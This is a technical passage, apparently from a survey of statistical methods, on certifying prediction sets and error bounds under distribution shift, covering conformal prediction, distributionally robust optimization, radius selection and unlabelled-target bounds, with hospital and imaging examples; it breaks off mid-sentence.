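This derivation concerns shifts in scores. If the score has a Lipschitz constant $k$, a movement of $\varepsilon$ in the data changes the score by at most $k\varepsilon$. Aolaritei and colleagues found that estimates of this constant gave loose bounds for image classifiers. They used $k=2$ instead because it was enough to reach the target coverage in their experiments. The thresholds are therefore valid for the stated change in scores, but the experiments do not prove they are valid for a stated change in pixels.

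Defining the uncertainty set over scores from the start is often better. A new scanner can change every image but leave almost every score nearly unchanged. A small set of score distributions would then contain the shift, whereas a total variation set over images would have to include every possible image distribution. However, the scores are calculated using the true answers, so measuring their distribution at the new hospital requires labelled data from it. Without such data, analysts have to estimate or assume a radius.

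### Treating covariate and conditional shift separately

An f-divergence set over whole examples uses a single radius for changes in inputs and changes in outcomes. This is wasteful when unlabelled target data can show how the inputs have changed. Ai and Ren (2024), in *Not all distributional shifts are equal*, reserve the worst-case allowance for the part that such data cannot reveal, the change in outcomes given the inputs. They assume

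$$D_f\big(Q_{Y\mid X=x},\,P_{Y\mid X=x}\big)\le\rho$$

for almost every input $x$, and place no limit on the size of the covariate shift.

The method first weights each calibration score by the density ratio of its input, so that the weighted sample resembles the target population. It then takes a quantile of the weighted scores at the higher level given by $g$. The new input also receives a weight, which is attached to an infinite score and plays the same role as the $n+1$ in split conformal prediction. If $\rho=0$, only the weighting remains. If the inputs do not shift, the result is the method of Cauchois and colleagues.

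Suppose the share of older patients in the hospital example rises from 20% to 50%, and the distribution of outcomes at each age can also shift by a chi-squared divergence of up to 0.05, defined with the factor of 1/2. A single divergence ball needs a radius of 0.36 to cover both changes, which requires using the 98.9% quantile of the source errors. Ai and Ren's method uses the 96.1% quantile of the reweighted errors.

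| What may change | Quantile used for 90% coverage | Threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 90% | 4.2 days |
| Total variation shift of 5 points | 95% | 5.6 days |
| Half a day for all errors, 5% anywhere | 95%, plus half a day | 6.1 days |
| Chi-squared shift of 0.05 | 96.1% | 6.2 days |
| Older patients rise to 50% | 90%, reweighted | 5.3 days |
| The same, plus a conditional shift of 0.05 | 96.1%, reweighted | 7.9 days |
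| The same two changes, covered by a single set | 98.9% | 9.2 days |

The interval of 7.9 days is still nearly twice as wide as the original. Some widening is unavoidable because errors are larger in the new population, as the 5.3-day threshold shows. The remaining 2.6 days protect against a worst-case change in outcomes.

The guarantee also depends on the weights, which analysts usually have to estimate. Ai and Ren prove that the loss of coverage is at most half the average error in the normalised weights, multiplied by the slope of $g$ at the chosen level. The slope is 1 if $\rho=0$, which makes no allowance for conditional shift, and 1.75 at the 96.1% level. An average error of 0.1 in the weights could reduce coverage by up to 5 percentage points in the first case and nearly 9 in the second. Ai and Ren also propose a version whose loss depends on the product of the error in the weights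 and the error in a model that predicts quantiles of the scores. That loss is small if either the weights or the predicted quantiles are accurate enough.

The choice of divergence for outcomes matters as much as before. With total variation, the thresholds are finite only if $\rho<\alpha$. Ai and Ren state the condition for their guarantee as $\alpha\ge\rho/2$, which fits total variation defined without its usual factor of one half. Their definition includes that factor, so the condition is $\alpha\ge\rho$.

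### Coverage for the calibration sample in hand

A hospital has only one calibration sample, but the guarantees so far average over all the samples it might have drawn. If its sample happens to contain few difficult patients, the threshold will be too low for every future patient. In *A Unified Perspective on Conformal Prediction and Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization*, Long, Zhao and colleagues (2026) found that this is common. In tests without any shift, they drew 1,000 random calibration samples of 1,000 examples each. On ImageNet, split conformal prediction averaged 90.1% coverage, but only 55% of the samples gave at least 90%.

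A stronger guarantee is that coverage reaches $1-\alpha$ with probability at least $1-\delta$ over the draw of the calibration sample, which requires a higher threshold. For a continuous score, a threshold is high enough exactly when it is at least the true $(1-\alpha)$-quantile. The number of calibration scores below that quantile follows a binomial distribution, so an analyst can calculate which ranked calibration score to use as the threshold so that it is high enough with probability at least $1-\delta$. Bounding the binomial probability with Hoeffding's or Bernstein's inequality gives simpler formulas. The Hoeffding version raises the quantile level by $\sqrt{\ln(1/\delta)/(2n)}$.

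With too few examples, even the largest score may be too low. It falls below the true quantile only if all $n$ scores do, which has probability $(1-\alpha)^n$. A finite threshold is therefore available from the exact calculation when $(1-\alpha)^n\le\delta$. Long and colleagues give these minimum calibration sizes for 95% confidence:

| Target coverage | Exact binomial | Bernstein | Hoeffding |
|---|---|---|---|
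| 80% | 14 | 86 | 47 |
| 90% | 29 | 172 | 170 |
| 95% | 59 | 343 | 639 |
| 99% | 299 | 1,712 | 15,178 |
| 99.9% | 2,995 | 17,119 | 1,499,866 |

These are the sizes at which the threshold first becomes finite, and at that point it may still be far higher than necessary.

Allowing for shift increases the minimum calibration sample size because it requires a higher quantile. To guarantee 90% coverage under a total variation shift of 5 points, the hospital needs 95% coverage on the source, which raises the exact minimum from 29 to 59. The minimum is 76 for the chi-squared set that requires the 96.1% quantile. Long and colleagues prove the corresponding result for Lévy-Prokhorov sets. Their Hoeffding version uses the level $1-\alpha+\rho+\sqrt{\ln(1/\delta)/(2n)}$ and then adds $\varepsilon$ to the threshold.

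### Conformal and DRO thresholds

Distributionally robust optimization (DRO) allows for sampling error by adding a fixed amount to the quantile's value, whereas conformal prediction corrects the quantile's level. DRO draws a $W_\infty$ ball of radius $r$ around the calibration sample and uses the highest $(1-\alpha)$-quantile of any distribution in the ball. No score can move by more than $r$, so the threshold is the sample's $(1-\alpha)$-quantile plus $r$.

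For the DRO threshold to have the stronger guarantee, the set must contain the true score distribution with probability at least $1-\delta$. Long and colleagues show that it does if

$$r=\frac1m\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{2n}},$$

where the scores lie in a bounded interval and their density is at least $m>0$ throughout it. The square root is a limit on how far the sample's cumulative probabilities can be from the true ones. Dividing by $m$ converts this difference in probability into a distance between scores, since a given share of the data is spread over a longer interval where the density is low.

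The density assumption is strong. Normal and exponential scores violate it because they are unbounded, so the formula gives no radius for the hospital example. Analysts rarely know $m$ for real scores, and a single sparse region can make the radius very large. If scores are spread evenly between 0 and 1, then $m=1$, and 1,000 examples give a radius of 0.043 at 95% confidence. If the density drops to 0.1 anywhere in the interval, even far from the threshold, the radius becomes 0.43.

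In the same units, the Hoeffding correction is approximately $\sqrt{\ln(1/\delta)/(2n)}$ divided by the density at the target quantile. This density is at least $m$, so the certified DRO correction is always larger for large samples. DRO gives a finite threshold for any sample size, but the threshold is of little use when the sample is very small. For example, if scores are spread evenly between 0 and 1, a single example gives a radius of 1.36, which exceeds the whole range.

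Users often choose a smaller radius by trial and error, which can give good thresholds but loses the guarantee for the true distribution. For exponential scores with a mean of 1, the true 90% quantile is 2.30. With 1,000 examples, Long and colleagues obtained an average threshold of 2.48 from DRO with a tuned radius, compared with 2.80 from the Hoeffding version of conformal prediction. Much of that gap arises because Hoeffding's inequality is loose. The exact binomial version of conformal prediction would average about 2.47 and needs no tuning.

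Long and colleagues also compared the methods on real data, using tuned DRO radii and a 90% target for both coverage and confidence. One task was to classify ImageNet photographs into 1,000 classes with a ResNet-152 network. Another was to predict the positions of road users six seconds ahead in nuScenes, a driving dataset. For this task, the prediction set is a circle around the predicted position.

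| Method | ImageNet: samples with at least 90% coverage | ImageNet: mean classes per set | Driving: samples with at least 90% coverage | Driving: mean radius of circle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Split conformal | 54.7% | 1.8 | 55.4% | 24.0 m |
| Conformal, exact binomial | 90.4% | 2.0 | 89.0% | 24.8 m |
| Conformal, Bernstein | 99.6% | 2.4 | 99.7% | 26.2 m |
| Conformal, Hoeffding | 100% | 2.7 | 100% | 26.8 m |
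| DRO, smaller radius | 90.6% | 2.3 | 92.9% | 24.9 m |
| DRO, larger radius | 96.5% | 3.0 | 100% | 26.9 m |

The exact binomial method achieves the stronger guarantee with sets only slightly larger than those from split conformal prediction. Its measured coverage of 89.0% on the driving data is compatible with the guarantee, because the method leaves almost no margin above its 90% target and the measurement has sampling error.

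DRO does about as well on the driving data, where a larger threshold means a larger circle. On ImageNet, scores cannot exceed 1, and adding a fixed amount sometimes pushes the threshold past that limit. With the larger radius, this happened in 6% of trials, and the prediction sets in those trials contained all 1,000 classes. The average of 3.0 classes excludes those trials, and including them raises it to 63. The same problem occurred when a language model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, answered exam questions with four options. At the larger of the two radii tested, DRO returned all four options in 16% of trials, while the conformal methods never did.

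## Choosing the size of the set

In the comparison of conformal and DRO thresholds, the test data came from the same source as the calibration data, so the radius only had to cover sampling error from the finite calibration sample. A hospital that adopts a model also needs the radius to cover the difference between its patients and the source.

Zeng and Lam (2021), in *Generalization Bounds with Minimal Dependency on Hypothesis Class via Distributionally Robust Optimization*, add the two allowances together. If $\hat P$ is a sample from the source $P$, the triangle inequality gives

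$$W(\hat P,Q)\ \le\ W(\hat P,P)+W(P,Q).$$

A Wasserstein set centred on the sample therefore contains the target if its radius is at least the sum on the right.

### Allowing for a finite sample

The first term shrinks slowly when the data have many dimensions. For source distributions in which extreme values are rare enough, Zeng and Lam quote a 2015 result of Fournier and Guillin. With probability at least $1-\delta$ and a large enough sample,

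$$W(\hat P,P)\ \le\ \left(\frac{\ln(c_1/\delta)}{c_2\,n}\right)^{1/\max(d,2)},$$

where $n$ is the number of examples, $d$ is the number of dimensions, and $c_1$ and $c_2$ depend on $d$ and on how rare extreme values are. Halving this radius takes four times as much data in one dimension and 1,024 times as much in ten. For a 32-by-32 colour photograph, which has 3,072 pixel values, the factor has 925 digits. Analysts seldom know the two constants, so the formula describes a rate and doesn't supply a usable radius.

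The slow rate comes from the Wasserstein distance itself, so a better proof would not remove it. Suppose the data are spread evenly over a ten-dimensional cube with sides of length 1. Turning the sample into this distribution means moving mass to every point of the cube, and that mass must travel at least the distance from the point to its nearest sample point. Comparing the volume of the cube with that of balls around the sample points shows that the Wasserstein distance is at least 0.33 for any 10,000 points and at least 0.21 for any million. In one dimension, the distance for 10,000 random points is typically about 0.003. The distance shrinks faster for data that lie in a flat subspace of fewer dimensions, because all the mass can move within that subspace.

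A different distance can avoid the problem. The maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) compares the average values of many smooth functions under two distributions, and a similarity measure called a kernel determines which functions it uses. Zeng and Lam use the sampling allowance

$$\frac{K}{\sqrt n}\left(1+\sqrt{2\ln(1/\delta)}\right),$$

where $K$ is a limit on the size of the kernel. With $K=1$, 10,000 examples and 99% confidence, this is 0.040 in any number of dimensions. In return, the loss itself must belong to the kernel's family of functions. With the popular Gaussian kernel, even a simple polynomial does not belong, and neither does the 0-1 loss, because it jumps. Zeng and Lam extend their result to one class of losses outside the family by approximating them, but the error then shrinks only as a power of $\ln n$.

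Like Hellinger sets, chi-squared sets centred on a sample cannot contain a continuous source. Zeng and Lam give a radius for sources with a finite number of outcomes, but their proof requires at least $10^6m^2/(p_{\min}^3\delta^2)$ examples, where $m$ is the number of outcomes, $p_{\min}$ is the probability of the rarest, and $1-\delta$ is the confidence level. For ten equally likely outcomes and 95% confidence, this minimum is 40 trillion examples.

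These requirements all come from making the set contain the source distribution, which a valid certificate doesn't require. A bound is valid as long as some distribution in the set has an expected loss at least as high as the true expected loss. Guo (2026), in *Learning the Center and Radius of Wasserstein Ambiguity Sets for Data-Driven Decision Making*, proves that the smallest radius that gives a valid certificate with a chosen probability is never larger than the smallest radius for which the set contains the source distribution.

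The radius needed to cover the gap for one loss can be much smaller than the radius needed for the set to contain the true distribution. Suppose a loss lies between 0 and 1, and its worst-case average rises by 0.5 for each unit of radius. With 10,000 examples, Hoeffding's inequality implies with 99% confidence that the true average loss is at most 0.015 above the sample average. A radius of 0.03 covers that gap, whereas containing the true distribution in the ten-dimensional cube requires a radius of at least 0.33. Zeng and Lam describe several results that use this idea to obtain an allowance of order $1/\sqrt n$ in any dimension. The allowance is proportional to the standard deviation of the loss for f-divergences, and to its gradient or Lipschitz constant for Wasserstein sets. However, a radius chosen for one loss may be too small for another, including the loss of a model selected on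 the same data.

In an experiment by Guo on 4,000 simulated portfolio tasks with five assets each, one method set the radius by resampling the data. Its sets never contained the true distribution of returns, according to a numerical approximation of the Wasserstein distance, but the certified cost was at least as high as the estimated true cost in every task.

### What a domain classifier implies

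A larger sample does not reduce the distance between source and target. For example, if a new hospital is at an MMD of 0.20 from the source, the required radius is 0.240 with 10,000 examples and 0.204 with a million. Estimating this distance requires information about the target, which is often limited to unlabelled inputs.

Suppose a developer trains a second network to distinguish source images from the new hospital's images. On held-out images, its balanced accuracy, the average of its accuracies on the two groups, is 95%. Let $A$ be the event that the network classifies an image as coming from the target. Then

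$$Q(A)+\big(1-P(A)\big)=2\times0.95,\qquad\text{so}\qquad Q(A)-P(A)=0.90.$$

The total variation distance is therefore at least 0.90, ignoring sampling error. Since $H^2\ge1-\sqrt{1-\mathrm{TV}^2}$, the Hellinger distance is at least 0.75. Adding the diagnoses to the images cannot reduce either distance.

If a diagnostic model has a source error of 10%, the Hellinger certificate at a radius of 0.75 allows an error of about 98%, and the total variation certificate allows 100%. Suppose the diagnoses arrive and the model's error at the new hospital turns out to be 15%. The Hellinger distance between the source distribution of answers (90% correct, 10% wrong) and the target distribution (85% correct, 15% wrong) is only 0.054, and a certificate with that radius would have given a bound of exactly 15%.

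The table repeats the calculation for other domain classifiers. All the numbers in this example are illustrative arithmetic from the formulas, not experimental results.

| Balanced accuracy of the domain classifier | Total variation, at least | Hellinger distance, at least | Hellinger certificate for 10% source error, at least |
|---|---|---|---|
| 55% | 0.10 | 0.07 | 17% |
| 60% | 0.20 | 0.14 | 25% |
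| 75% | 0.50 | 0.37 | 56% |
| 90% | 0.80 | 0.63 | 90% |
| 95% | 0.90 | 0.75 | 98% |

As with the chest X-rays, the distance of 0.75 includes every difference the domain classifier can detect, whether or not it affects the diagnosis, while 0.054 measures only the change in the model's error rate.

Small differences also accumulate. If $k$ attributes are independent of each other in both distributions, and each one shifts by a Hellinger distance $h$, the overall distance is

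$$H=\sqrt{1-(1-h^2)^k}.$$

If ten attributes each shift by 0.1, the overall distance is 0.31. For a model with 10% source error, the certificate rises from 20% when one attribute shifts to 48% when all ten do, even if the model ignores the other nine. An image has so many attributes that a distance close to the maximum is unsurprising.

The developer cannot calculate the smaller distance of 0.054 before the target labels arrive, because it depends on the target error. With a source error of 10%, that distance corresponds to a target error of either 15% or 5.9%, so knowing it would already give the developer almost all the information the certificate was meant to provide. Once the labels are available, the developer can measure the error directly.

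### Expert judgement and past shifts

Experts can often judge how much a familiar group might grow, even though few have an intuition for Hellinger distance. For example, clinicians might say that older patients could rise from 20% to 50% of the total. The Hellinger distance is then at least 0.23, however the other attributes change. This gives a minimum radius. The true distance may be much larger, because other attributes will probably change too, and an expert who considers attributes one at a time will miss their combined effect.

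Basing the radius on measured differences between earlier sites or years is less subjective. An analyst could measure the distance from the source to each of several other hospitals and use the largest as the radius. If the new hospital is exchangeable with those $k$ hospitals, the chance that it lies farther away is at most $1/(k+1)$. With five earlier hospitals that chance is at most one in six, and 95% confidence requires 19 hospitals. A change without precedent, such as a new kind of scanner, breaks the exchangeability assumption. The distances are also hard to measure, and if they are all close to the largest possible value, as for the chest X-rays, the radius is useless.

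A typical past shift is a poor choice of radius because about half of past shifts are larger. Cauchois and colleagues used roughly this rule in experiments on nine regression datasets, with shifts they had constructed themselves. Their radius of 0.01 was about the median chi-squared divergence across datasets and strengths of shift. On the aerofoil dataset they report a divergence of 3.65, yet average coverage stayed above the 95% target, presumably because the inputs had shifted much more than the model's scores.

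If an earlier hospital has labelled data, the analyst can measure the shift in scores directly. The Lévy-Prokhorov sets of Aolaritei and colleagues require two numbers, a distance that every score may move and a share $\rho$ of scores that may change arbitrarily. Many pairs of these numbers give a set that contains the same shift. In the hospital-stay example, suppose older patients rise from 20% to 50% of patients. If the distance is zero, the set contains this shift when $\rho=0.075$, and the threshold for 90% coverage is 7.2 days. If the distance is half a day, $\rho=0.028$ is enough, and the threshold falls to 5.3 days, which is almost exactly the threshold that gives 90% coverage in the new population. An analyst who records only one pair for each past shift may therefore choose a set that is much more pessimistic than necessary.

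### Searching the source data for hard regions

Cauchois and colleagues propose a way to estimate the radius without any data from another site. They assume that future data could shift towards any sizeable region of the source inputs, so the prediction sets should have the required coverage in each such region. The procedure has four steps:

1. Draw many random directions in the space of inputs.
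2. For each direction, consider the slabs of inputs between two parallel planes perpendicular to it. Among the slabs that contain at least a share $\delta$ of the data, find the one with the lowest coverage.
3. Raise the score threshold until the worst slab has the required coverage for a chosen proportion of the directions, such as 95%.
4. Calculate the f-divergence radius that would give the same threshold.

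The resulting radius can be much smaller than the distance to the hardest region. In the hospital-stay example, suppose the procedure considers only age and sets $\delta$ at 20%. The hardest region contains the older patients, who need a threshold of 6.9 days for 90% coverage. That threshold covers 97.2% of all source patients, which corresponds to a chi-squared radius of 0.095, defined with the factor of one half. The divergence between older patients and the whole source is 2, about 21 times as large. The radius is smaller because the procedure measures how a shift affects coverage, using the labels in the source data.

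It cannot detect a kind of difficulty that is absent from the source data. If the model's typical errors doubled at every age, the 6.9-day threshold would cover only 86% of patients. The radius of 0.095 protects against changes in outcomes only if they shift the scores by at most that amount, and the source data cannot show that a future change will be that small.

Random directions may also miss the worst one. In 1,000 dimensions, a random direction is typically almost perpendicular to any particular one, with a cosine of about 0.03 for the angle between them. Cauchois and colleagues therefore offer a faster method, which predicts the scores from the inputs by linear regression and searches only along the fitted direction. They prove that this finds the worst region in large samples if scores rise steadily in one direction and that direction is the worst for every threshold. The condition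 holds, for example, when the inputs are normally distributed and the noise in the outcome grows in one direction. They call the assumption strong and the method heuristic, and they describe the right level of robustness as an open question.

### Unlabelled target data

Unlabelled data from the new hospital show only how its inputs have changed, and a domain classifier gives only a lower bound on the size of that change. If the classifier does no better than chance, the distributions may be similar, or it may have missed the difference.

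A better classifier would not solve this problem for total variation or Hellinger distance. Suppose the source is continuous and the target draws at random from a fixed list of a billion source images. Both distances are 1, because the source has zero probability of producing an image on the list. Yet 10,000 images from this target would look like a fresh source sample unless an image appeared twice, which has a probability of about 5%. No test on samples of this size can reliably distinguish the target from the source, so any small upper limit on the distance must rely on assumptions, such as a smooth density ratio.

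The Wasserstein distance between two distributions is at most the distance between their samples plus a sampling allowance for each, but in high dimensions those allowances shrink slowly as the samples grow. Unlabelled data are more useful for correcting known changes in the inputs than for certifying that no others have occurred.

### Calibrating on earlier tasks

If an organisation has deployed similar models many times, it can treat the distance itself as something to predict. Guo applies split conformal prediction to this problem, with whole tasks in place of single examples. For each of $T$ earlier tasks, suppose the analyst knows the Wasserstein distance $R_t$ between the true distribution and the centre of the set. A model $f$, trained on other tasks, predicts this distance from features $Z_t$ such as the sample size or the volatility of the data. The radius for a new task is

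$$\hat\varepsilon=\max\{0,\ f(Z_{\text{new}})+S_{(k)}\},\qquad k=\lceil(T+1)(1-\beta)\rceil,$$

where $S_{(k)}$ is the $k$-th smallest of the errors $R_t-f(Z_t)$. If the new task is exchangeable with the earlier ones, the set contains its true distribution with probability at least $1-\beta$.

Guo also tests sets centred on a prediction instead of a sample, using a generative network that predicts each task's distribution from side information. A good prediction moves the centre closer to the true distribution, so the radius can be smaller. The main test used 1,000 simulated tasks in each of four conditions, with a target of 95% containment.

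| Condition | Sample as centre | Learned centre | Learned centre with safety margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Side information within the training range | 95.3% | 94.7% | 99.1% |
| Unseen low values | 95.5% | 91.0% | 97.6% |
| Unseen high values | 95.5% | 76.2% | 95.6% |
| Deliberately misspecified model | 68.9% | 19.4% | 33.2% |
| All four conditions | 88.8% | 70.3% | 81.4% |

Both methods came close to the target on tasks like those used for calibration. The learned centre did worse as the new tasks became less similar to these, and neither method worked in the misspecified condition. The overall figures weight the four conditions equally, so they do not predict how often the methods would fail in practice. The results do show that calibrating the radius replaces the assumption that the new data resemble the old data with the assumption that the new shift resembles earlier shifts.

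The percentages are also approximate, because Guo used a regularised substitute for the Wasserstein distance that is easier to compute, and measured it on 64 points. In a separate check, the calculation converged in ten of 12 cases, and in those ten it differed from an exact calculation by an average of 25%.

Even with exchangeable tasks, the guarantee holds only on average over all of them. In simulations of deciding how much stock to order, the method achieved 95.5% containment over 25,000 tasks, but the rate ranged from 84% to 98% across combinations of demand distribution and sample size. Some of the lowest rates occurred for small, contaminated samples.

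Real applications rarely have enough earlier tasks. Guo's study of historical investment returns had 12 calibration tasks for each decision. For 95% confidence, $k=\lceil13\times0.95\rceil=13$, but there are only 12 errors, so the radius is infinite. A finite radius requires at least 19 tasks for 95% confidence and 99 for 99%. Outside simulations, the true distances $R_t$ are also unknown. They can be replaced by estimates that each exceed the true distance with probability at least $1-\gamma$, but this lowers the guaranteed containment to $1-\beta-\gamma$.

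When tasks arrive in sequence, the radius can be adjusted in response to past failures. In a simulated series of 1,500 time points with an abrupt change, sets with a fixed radius from split conformal prediction contained the target only 59% of the time, and coverage never recovered. A rule that adjusted the radius after each result reached 95% coverage and recovered after 123 observations. Such a rule needs regular feedback about the target and offers little protection immediately after a sudden change.

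### The smallest shift that breaks a limit

An analyst who cannot defend any particular radius can reverse the procedure by choosing the worst acceptable performance and finding the smallest shift that violates it. The group size $\alpha^*$ of Li and colleagues is an example of this approach. Gupta and Rothenhäusler (2021), in *The s-value*, and Namkoong, Ma and Glynn (2022), in *Minimax Optimal Estimation of Stability Under Distribution Shift*, measure the size of the shift by KL divergence. For a limit $c$ above the source loss, and a loss that can exceed $c$, the smallest breaking shift is

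$$D^*=\inf\{\mathrm{KL}(Q,P):\mathbb{E}_Q\,\ell\ge c\}=\sup_{\lambda\ge0}\left\{\lambda c-\ln\mathbb{E}_P\,e^{\lambda\ell}\right\}.$$

Gupta and Rothenhäusler report $s=e^{-D^*}$, which lies between 0 and 1. A value near 1 means that a tiny shift is enough. They originally defined $s$ using the smallest shift that makes a statistical quantity, such as an estimated treatment effect, equal to zero. Subtracting $c$ from the expected loss puts a performance limit in the same form.

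This approach lets users specify an acceptable loss, which is usually easier than specifying a distance. Namkoong and colleagues show that $D^*$ is statistically harder to estimate when the acceptable loss is much higher than the current loss. The formula then uses a larger $\lambda$, so the average of $e^{\lambda\ell}$ depends more on rare, high losses, and a sample may contain few of them.

The result is hard to interpret. For a model with 10% source error and a limit of 15%, $D^*$ is 0.012 and $s$ is 0.988. The probability that $n$ independent cases from the source have an average loss of at least $c$ is at most $s^n$, which is 29% for 100 cases. This bound describes chance variation within the source, not how likely the new hospital is to differ from the source by $D^*$. To decide whether 0.012 is a large shift, the analyst needs the same knowledge about plausible shifts that was missing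 when choosing a radius.

For error rates, $D^*$ depends only on the source error and the limit, so it adds no information about where the model's errors fall, and neither do the f-divergence bounds.

Restricting which variables can shift makes the calculation more informative. Gupta and Rothenhäusler also propose s-values for particular variables. In the invented sepsis example, the overall error is 5%. Suppose the highest acceptable error is 10%.

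| What may change | Smallest KL divergence that raises the error to 10% | s-value |
|---|---|---|
| Any part of the distribution | 0.021 | 0.98 |
| The mix of patients by age and testing | 0.86 | 0.42 |
| The mix of patients by age | No shift is enough | 0 |

Changing the age mix alone cannot make the average error exceed the limit because older patients have an average error of 7.8%. If testing can change too, the calculation also identifies the patient mix that exceeds the limit with the smallest divergence. Older tested patients would have to rise from 15% to more than 70% of the total, assuming the error rate in each group stays the same. Clinicians can judge whether that is plausible at their hospital without interpreting a KL divergence of 0.86.

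## Tightening the bound with unlabelled target data

A hospital about to adopt a model often has thousands of its own patient records but no confirmed diagnoses for them. The records show how its patients differ from the source patients, so an analyst can guard against the changes in inputs that occurred instead of every possible change. The relation between inputs and diagnoses remains unknown, so every bound that relies on unlabelled data needs an assumption about it.

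### What inputs alone cannot settle

Suppose a model marks each of 10,000 unlabelled chest X-rays as pneumonia or healthy. The true diagnoses could match the model's predictions on every X-ray or contradict them on every one. The X-rays are the same in both cases, so a method that uses only the X-rays has to give the same bound on the model's error for both, and that bound must be 100% to be valid. More unlabelled X-rays would not lower it.

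Rosenfeld and Garg (2023), in *(Almost) Provable Error Bounds Under Distribution Shift via Disagreement Discrepancy*, say that it is impossible to bound error under distribution shift without assumptions. *Certified Learning under Distribution Shift* (2026) likewise says that if $p(y\mid x)$ may change, a certified bound needs an extra term that unlabelled target data cannot determine.

### Reweighting under covariate shift

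The simplest assumption is covariate shift. The target loss is then the average of the source losses, each weighted by the density ratio of its input, $w(x)=q(x)/p(x)$. This method, importance weighting, needs no radius because the weights come from data instead of a search for the worst case. For the pale and dark slides, it gives the true target error of 11%, whereas the tightest of the four f-divergence certificates was 22.8%.

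The cost is a noisier estimate, because a few source examples may carry most of the weight. A common rule of thumb, which *Conformal Predictive Systems Under Covariate Shift* (2024) also mentions, expresses the loss as an effective sample size:

$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{\left(\sum_i w_i\right)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2}\approx\frac{n}{1+\chi^2},$$

where $\chi^2$ is the chi-squared divergence between the inputs, defined without the factor of one half. The table applies the formula to 1,000 source patients when older patients make up half of the target.

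| Older patients in the source | Weight of each older patient | Effective sample size |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 2.5 | 640 |
| 5% | 10 | 190 |
| 2% | 25 | 78 |
| 0.5% | 100 | 20 |

In the last row, five patients determine half of the estimate. For the chest X-rays, where the divergence is at least about 4,200, the 8,388 test films from Mount Sinai would be equivalent to about two films at most. *Beyond Discrepancy* (2024) notes that an analysis based on density ratios treats generalisation from source data alone as impossible if the source lacks some of the target's inputs entirely, even if the two populations are related in some other way.

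The effective sample size describes typical variance, and a formal guarantee can be much looser than it suggests. *Sharp training-conditional coverage for conformal prediction under covariate shift* (2026) gives an example in which the ratio is about 21 in one region and 0.99 elsewhere. Bounds that scale with the largest ratio are as loose as if the calibration set were 21 times smaller. But these ratios imply that the region holds only about 0.05% of the source, so the effective sample size is still roughly 80% of the actual sample size. The paper avoids much of this looseness by capping the largest ratios at a certified level.

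Ai and Ren's prediction sets already used such weights. In the simpler method of *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift* (2019), which makes no allowance for conditional shift, Tibshirani and colleagues give calibration example $i$ the probability

$$p_i(x)=\frac{w(X_i)}{\sum_j w(X_j)+w(x)}$$

when the new input is $x$. The remaining probability again goes to an infinite score. As *KMM-CP* (2026) explains, the coverage guarantee is exact if the weights are known and the source can produce every kind of input found in the target. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) describes the equivalent method for label shift, with weights based on class frequencies.

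Large weights can make these sets useless. Suppose the calibration sample has 98 younger patients and two older ones, and each older patient has a weight of 25. The calibration weights add up to about 100, so for a new older patient, the infinite score gets a probability of $25/125=20\%$. For 90% coverage, the method must return every possible answer. With 1,000 calibration patients in the same proportions, that probability falls to 2.4%.

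Analysts usually estimate the weights with a classifier that separates source inputs from target inputs. *Certify or Refuse* (2026) proves a limit on any such approach for models that may decline to answer. The analyst wants to certify that the model answers enough cases and has an acceptable error rate on those it answers. Suppose the analyst has labelled source data and unlabelled target data, but knows only an upper bound of 2 or more on the density ratio. In the case the paper analyses, for any sample size there are targets on which the model could meet both requirements, yet no valid procedure certifies it more than half the time. The paper's practical method therefore requires the analyst to specify a finite set of possible shifts in advance.

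### The domain-adaptation bound

Ben-David and others developed a bound that doesn't need density ratios. It considers a whole class $\mathcal H$ of models, such as all linear classifiers, and asks how differently pairs of them can behave on the two domains. Write $\mathrm{err}_P(h)$ and $\mathrm{err}_Q(h)$ for the error rates of a model $h$ on the source and target. In the form that *Entropic Projection Alignment* (2026) proves, the bound is

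$$\mathrm{err}_Q(h)\ \le\ \mathrm{err}_P(h)+\mathrm{disc}(P,Q)+\lambda,$$

with

$$\mathrm{disc}(P,Q)=\sup_{g,g'\in\mathcal H}\big|\Pr\nolimits_Q(g\ne g')-\Pr\nolimits_P(g\ne g')\big|,\qquad \lambda=\min_{g\in\mathcal H}\big\{\mathrm{err}_P(g)+\mathrm{err}_Q(g)\big\}.$$

The proof compares $h$ with the model $g^*$ that has the lowest combined error. Whenever $h$ is wrong on a target input, either $h$ disagrees with $g^*$ or $g^*$ is wrong too, so

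$$\mathrm{err}_Q(h)\le\Pr\nolimits_Q(h\ne g^*)+\mathrm{err}_Q(g^*).$$

The disagreement between $h$ and $g^*$ is at most $\mathrm{disc}(P,Q)$ higher on the target than on the source. On the source, they disagree only where at least one of them is wrong, which happens at a rate of at most $\mathrm{err}_P(h)+\mathrm{err}_P(g^*)$. Adding these terms gives the bound.

The source error is easy to measure with labelled source data. The discrepancy $\mathrm{disc}(P,Q)$ involves only predictions, so unlabelled inputs are enough to estimate it in principle, but searching over all pairs of models is usually intractable. The pair with the largest discrepancy may also be unrelated to $h$. If some pair agrees on every source input and disagrees on every target input, the discrepancy is 100% and the bound is vacuous for every model in the class, however well it performs.

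Measuring the joint error $\lambda$ requires target labels. This term accounts for the possibility that the labels are reversed. If the target has the same inputs as the source but opposite labels, the discrepancy is zero, but any model's source and target errors add up to 100%, so $\lambda$ is 100% and the bound is correct but vacuous. Assuming that $\lambda$ is small means assuming that one model in the class could do well on both domains.

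### A critic for one model

Rosenfeld and Garg tighten the bound by considering only the model that a user wants to deploy. They compare it with a second classifier $g$, called the critic, and define the disagreement discrepancy as

$$\Delta(h,g)=\Pr\nolimits_Q(h\ne g)-\Pr\nolimits_P(h\ne g).$$

If $g$ were the true labelling rule $y^*$, disagreement with it would be error, and so $\mathrm{err}_Q(h)=\mathrm{err}_P(h)+\Delta(h,y^*)$ exactly. The target labels are unknown, so the method looks for a simple alternative rule under which the model would do at least as badly:

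1. Keep the trained network fixed and give the critic, a linear classifier, either the network's internal features or the scores it assigns to each class.
2. Train the critic to match the model's predictions on source data and contradict them on target data.
3. Repeat with different starting points and settings, and keep the critic with the largest discrepancy on held-out data.
4. Add the discrepancy to the source error, with an allowance for sampling error.

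The key assumption is that $\Delta(h,y^*)\le\Delta(h,g)$ for the critic found in this way. With $n_P$ source examples and $n_Q$ target examples, the following bound then holds with probability at least $1-\delta$, where hats mark values measured on the samples:

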